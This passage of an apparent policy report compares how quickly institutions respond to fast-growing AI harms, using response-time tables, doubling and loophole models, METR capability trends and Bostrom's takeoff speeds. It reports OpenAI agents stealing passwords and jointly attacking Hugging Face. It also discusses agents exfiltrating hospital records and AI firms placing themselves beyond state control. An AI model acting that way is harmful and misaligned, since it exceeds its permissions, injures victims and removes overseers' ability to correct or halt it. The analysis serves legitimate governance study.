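| E-mini crash, 2010 | – | About half a second | Immediate | 5-second pause | Partly, exchanges cancelled extreme share trades | Yes |
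| Software flaws, 2025–26 | Median of 80 days from publication to attack | Up to 27 years | About 2 weeks to write a patch | Median of 43 days to install it | Rarely, once data leaks | Partly, automatic updates |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Under 47 hours | 11½ days | About 30 hours | At once | Partly, owners can replace stolen passwords | No, but OpenAI has since added one |
| Chip export controls, 2022–25 | 23 to 31 days | Weeks | Most of 344 and 517 days | At once for the H20 | No, buyers keep the chips | No |
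| EU AI Act | – | – | 1,198 days | 731 days | Depends on the use | Partly, some duties start at a computing threshold |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 29 days to comply | 10 days, including the decision | | 1 day | Not for the leaked data | No, but the legal power existed |
| US braking rule | – | – | 966 days | 1,881 days | Not for deaths and injuries | No |
| Production Web (fiction) | Days to years | Years | Never | Never | No | No |

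Writing the remedy was rarely the longest part of a response. The clearest exception is open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November 2026. In the other cases, the longest part was noticing the problem (OpenAI in July), deciding to act (the chip controls) or waiting for people to comply (the braking rule).

Adaptation time alone is a poor guide to how urgent a case was. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash mostly followed fixed instructions, yet the crash needed the fastest response in the table. Nvidia took about a month to offer a new chip. That is slow compared with software, but the company still stayed ahead of the export controls for most of two and a half years.

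The E-mini crash is the only documented case in which the whole response was set in advance, and the only one in which an institution responded within minutes. One crash is weak evidence for a general rule, but the responses in the other real cases were slower because someone first had to notice the problem and decide what to do.

These cases aren't a representative sample, because investigators write long reports about failures but not about rules that every company obeyed from the first day. The average response time in the table therefore isn't a useful estimate of how quickly institutions respond in general.

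### Harm that doubles

Two simple models help to show which response times matter. Both are arithmetic made for this comparison, not published results or forecasts.

In the first, harm doubles at a steady pace. If it doubles every T, then during a response time R it grows by a factor of

2^(R/T).

Suppose a society can bear a rise to M times the starting level. The longest response time it can afford is

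R = T × log₂ M.

Harm that doubles at a steady rate grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so a response has to come within that time to prevent a hundredfold rise. That is 6.6 days if the harm doubles daily, and about 27 months if it doubles every four months. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, cases in parts of Europe doubled roughly every three days, which would have given governments about 20 days to respond.

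The value of responding a day sooner also depends on T. It halves the final harm if harm doubles daily, but reduces it by about 0.6% if harm doubles every four months. In the slower case, officials might do better to spend the day checking their evidence.

Tolerating more harm adds little time to respond. A government that accepts a thousandfold rise instead of a hundredfold one gains only 3.3 doubling times, or a little over three days when harm doubles daily.

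A model in which harm keeps doubling is useful for the early period, while there are still plenty of targets and few people have begun to protect themselves. It fails over longer periods. If a fraud cost its victims $10,000 on the first day and twice as much each day after that, the daily loss would reach about $340 trillion after 35 days, the time the SEC took to approve its first halts for single stocks. That is roughly three times what the world economy produces in a year, and the fraud would run out of victims long before then.

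The starting level of harm also matters, because people may tolerate a hundredfold rise in spam but would not tolerate one in deaths from a serious accident.

### A new loophole after every patch

Some harm doesn't grow but keeps coming back. In the second model, firms find a new loophole after time a, and the regulator closes it after time r. The search then starts again. A loophole is open for this share of the time:

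r / (a + r).

| | Firms need 26 weeks to find a loophole | Firms need 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature closes it after 156 weeks | 86% | 99% |
| A regulator closes it after 4 weeks | 13% | 80% |

If AI cuts the search for loopholes from 26 weeks to one, the legislature loses little, because a loophole was already open most of the time. The regulator loses more, because it had been keeping up and now mostly would not. Faster adaptation therefore does the most harm where institutions were doing well, so a poor record in tax law is a weak guide to what AI would change elsewhere.

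The share depends only on the ratio of r to a. To bring it back to 13%, the regulator would have to close each loophole in about a day. It could also make loopholes harder to find by searching its drafts for them first or by writing standards instead of rules. If firms then took four weeks to find a loophole instead of one, the share would fall from 80% to 50%.

The chip controls resemble the top row. On about 94% of the 915 days between the first rule in October 2022 and the licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had a chip on offer that the rule in force at the time didn't cover. This dates each chip from its first press report, so customers could get one on a smaller share of days. An AI that designed chips instantly could have filled at most the remaining 6% of days.

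The model assumes that loopholes never run out. SocioHack partly supports this, since new loopholes were still appearing after dozens of patches, but the later ones earned less. Where gains shrink, the share of time with an open loophole overstates the damage. The model also assumes that patches hold. If firms can reopen a loophole by rewording the same scheme, loopholes are open more of the time than the formula predicts.

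A further assumption is that nobody recovers the gains later. Tax authorities can often recover them with interest, and a firm that expects to repay everything in three years has little reason to use the loophole.

Finally, the model allows only one open loophole at a time. If ten firms each searched a different part of the rules, still taking 26 weeks to find a loophole that the regulator then closed in four, at least one loophole would be open about 76% of the time. More searchers can hurt a regulator almost as much as faster ones, and cheap AI could make searchers both more numerous and faster.

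### How fast capabilities are growing

Nobody has a general figure for how fast harm from AI doubles. People often use the growth of AI capabilities instead, and the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long it takes people, at which a given model would succeed half the time.

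*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, however, it corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons.

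If harm doubled at these rates, it would rise a hundredfold in about 47 months at the slowest, 27 at the middle one and 19 at the fastest. Even 19 months would be enough time for many agency rules, but not for a law that took as long as the AI Act.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because the test set contains too few long tasks. A two-hour task is one that a newcomer to the project could do in two hours, and someone who knew the work well might need much less. The tasks also have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Real jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder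 to measure.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human experts needed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have used stronger experts for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

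However, doubling the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in horizons.

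### The pace at Anthropic

METR also looked for a change of pace inside one company. From August to October 2026 its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

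Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

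Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

Suppose that harm had been doubling every four months and its growth then sped up as much as Anthropic's index did. Harm would now double about every two months, and a hundredfold rise would take 14 months instead of 27. The acceleration began around October 2025, and METR published its findings about 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. A government that waited for those findings would have used nearly all of the 14 months on detection.

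KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic published its own risk report in August, but that METR judged that it "overall understates the level of acceleration". Even a routine test of a single model takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every release.

### Why harm need not grow as fast

A model that handles tasks twice as long doesn't cause twice as much harm, partly because tests overstate what models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is fast progress, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks while METR was rating the best models as able to handle tasks of 16 hours or more. The success rate ranged from 79%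 for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam concludes from such figures that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. His criticism is strongest against people who treat a benchmark as a measure of whole jobs, but it offers less reassurance about hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked.

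Results also speed up less than the work does. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The models improved only about twice as fast. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but there would still be a gap even if the employees had greatly overestimated theirs.

For harm to follow, somebody must also misuse a model or fail to contain it, and the target must be vulnerable. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited software flaws rose by 10% in half a year. At that rate it would take about 44 months to double, while AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. The comparison is rough, because the count measures flaws rather than damage and half a year is too short to show a trend, but so far attacks have grown far more slowly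 than the ability to carry them out.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Harm can also grow much faster than capability. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after one of them shared a way in, though none had become more capable. A small improvement in capability can also greatly increase harm if it gets a model past the last obstacle, since an intruder who completes only 31 steps of a 32-step attack may get nothing.

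To estimate how long they have to respond, officials should therefore measure the harm itself, such as exploited flaws, money lost or intrusions per week, and treat capability tests as an early warning. But the harm they most want to avoid may have no earlier cases to count.

### Bostrom's three takeoffs

The time available for a response is central to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with roughly human abilities to AI that far exceeds them. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

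Bostrom distinguishes slow, moderate and fast takeoffs by what people could do while they were happening. During a slow takeoff, governments could try one policy after another, train experts and build new institutions. A moderate takeoff would leave too little time to create new systems, though people could apply existing ones to the problem. In a fast takeoff, hardly anyone would have time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

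He describes the speed with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system contributes to its own improvement, that effort grows as the system improves, and progress accelerates unless further gains become harder at least as quickly.

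METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI now supplies a meaningful part of the research effort, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But people still direct the research, and KSL quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

Doubling times of a few months don't establish that takeoff will be moderate, because Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches roughly human ability, and the trend before that point doesn't determine the pace after it. Capability could also jump within days while factories, hospitals and armies took years to change. For governance, the time until AI can do serious damage matters more than the time until it reaches a given level of intelligence.

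### Remedies for different speeds

The first model helps match remedies to harms. The last column of this table divides each response time by 6.6 to give the shortest doubling time at which the harm would grow no more than a hundredfold before the response comes.

| Time available | Suitable remedy | Example and response time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | Pre-set halt | OpenAI's new rule for pausing work, 1 hour after a warning | 9 minutes |
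| Days to weeks | Emergency order | US order on Claude Fable 5, 3 days after launch | 11 hours |
| Months | Agency rule | CISA's patching deadlines, 244 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 37 days |
| Years | Statute or treaty | EU AI Act, 1,929 days from proposal to possible fines for model developers | 290 days |

These figures somewhat understate how long institutions take to respond, because they are measured from a warning, a launch or a proposal, and the problem may have begun earlier. They are also based on the assumption that the remedy works.

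A halt is the only remedy in the table for harm that doubles within minutes. It suits places with central control, such as an exchange, and it should be short. A company can pause for an hour on weak evidence because a false alarm would do little harm, but it needs stronger evidence to halt for several weeks.

An emergency order can stop harm that grows over days if the legal power already exists, as it did in Italy, and the recipient can comply at once. A time limit on the order and a quick appeal would reduce the harm from mistakes like those in the Fable 5 order more than acting more slowly would.

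Agency rules suit harm that takes months to become serious. Officials can hear from engineers, look for loopholes and give companies time to change their products. But harm that doubled every four months would grow about 240-fold in the 966 days needed to bring the braking rule into force, so an agency would need either a shorter procedure or a temporary order in the meantime.

Statutes and treaties are best used to address slow harm and to create the powers that faster remedies rely on. Harm that doubled every four months would grow more than 50,000-fold in the time the AI Act took. A treaty can be quicker when governments agree on the danger. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Ozone loss built up over decades, so a response that took less than four years was fast enough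 to prevent much of the damage.

A government can use more than one of these. The temporary halts of 2010 limited the harm while the exchanges spent years developing something better. But if a legislature waits for an emergency before it debates emergency powers, it has to complete the process in the bottom row of the table before it can use the one in the second row.

### Harm that leaves only prevention

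For some harms, even one instance is too many. In the first model, M is then 1. Since log₂ 1 is zero, the longest acceptable response time is also zero, however slowly the harm would have grown. Human extinction is the obvious example. A pandemic from an engineered virus comes close, because governments could still limit its spread but couldn't bring back the people who had already died.

Prevention is also the only complete remedy for a release that nobody can recall, such as a dangerous open-weight model, and for an attack that finishes before anyone notices. If agents copy a hospital's patient records in ten minutes, a rule that requires pausing them within an hour could stop them 50 minutes too late. The hospital would need limits on what any one account can read, or an automatic block on large transfers.

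Loss of control would be harder still to respond to, because it could remove governments' ability to respond at all. If the companies in Critch's story had already secured their factories against the state, even a perfect law passed overnight would change nothing. Governments would have to act while they could still inspect the companies and shut them down.

Preventive rules such as licensing delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. That delay is easier to defend for the few models that could cause irreversible harm than for most software. Prevention also requires officials to guess at dangers that nobody has yet seen. Stock exchanges improved their trading halts after the crashes of 1987, 2010 and 2015, but a permanent catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. Cautious tests, small trial releases and investigations of near misses can supply some of the missing experience.
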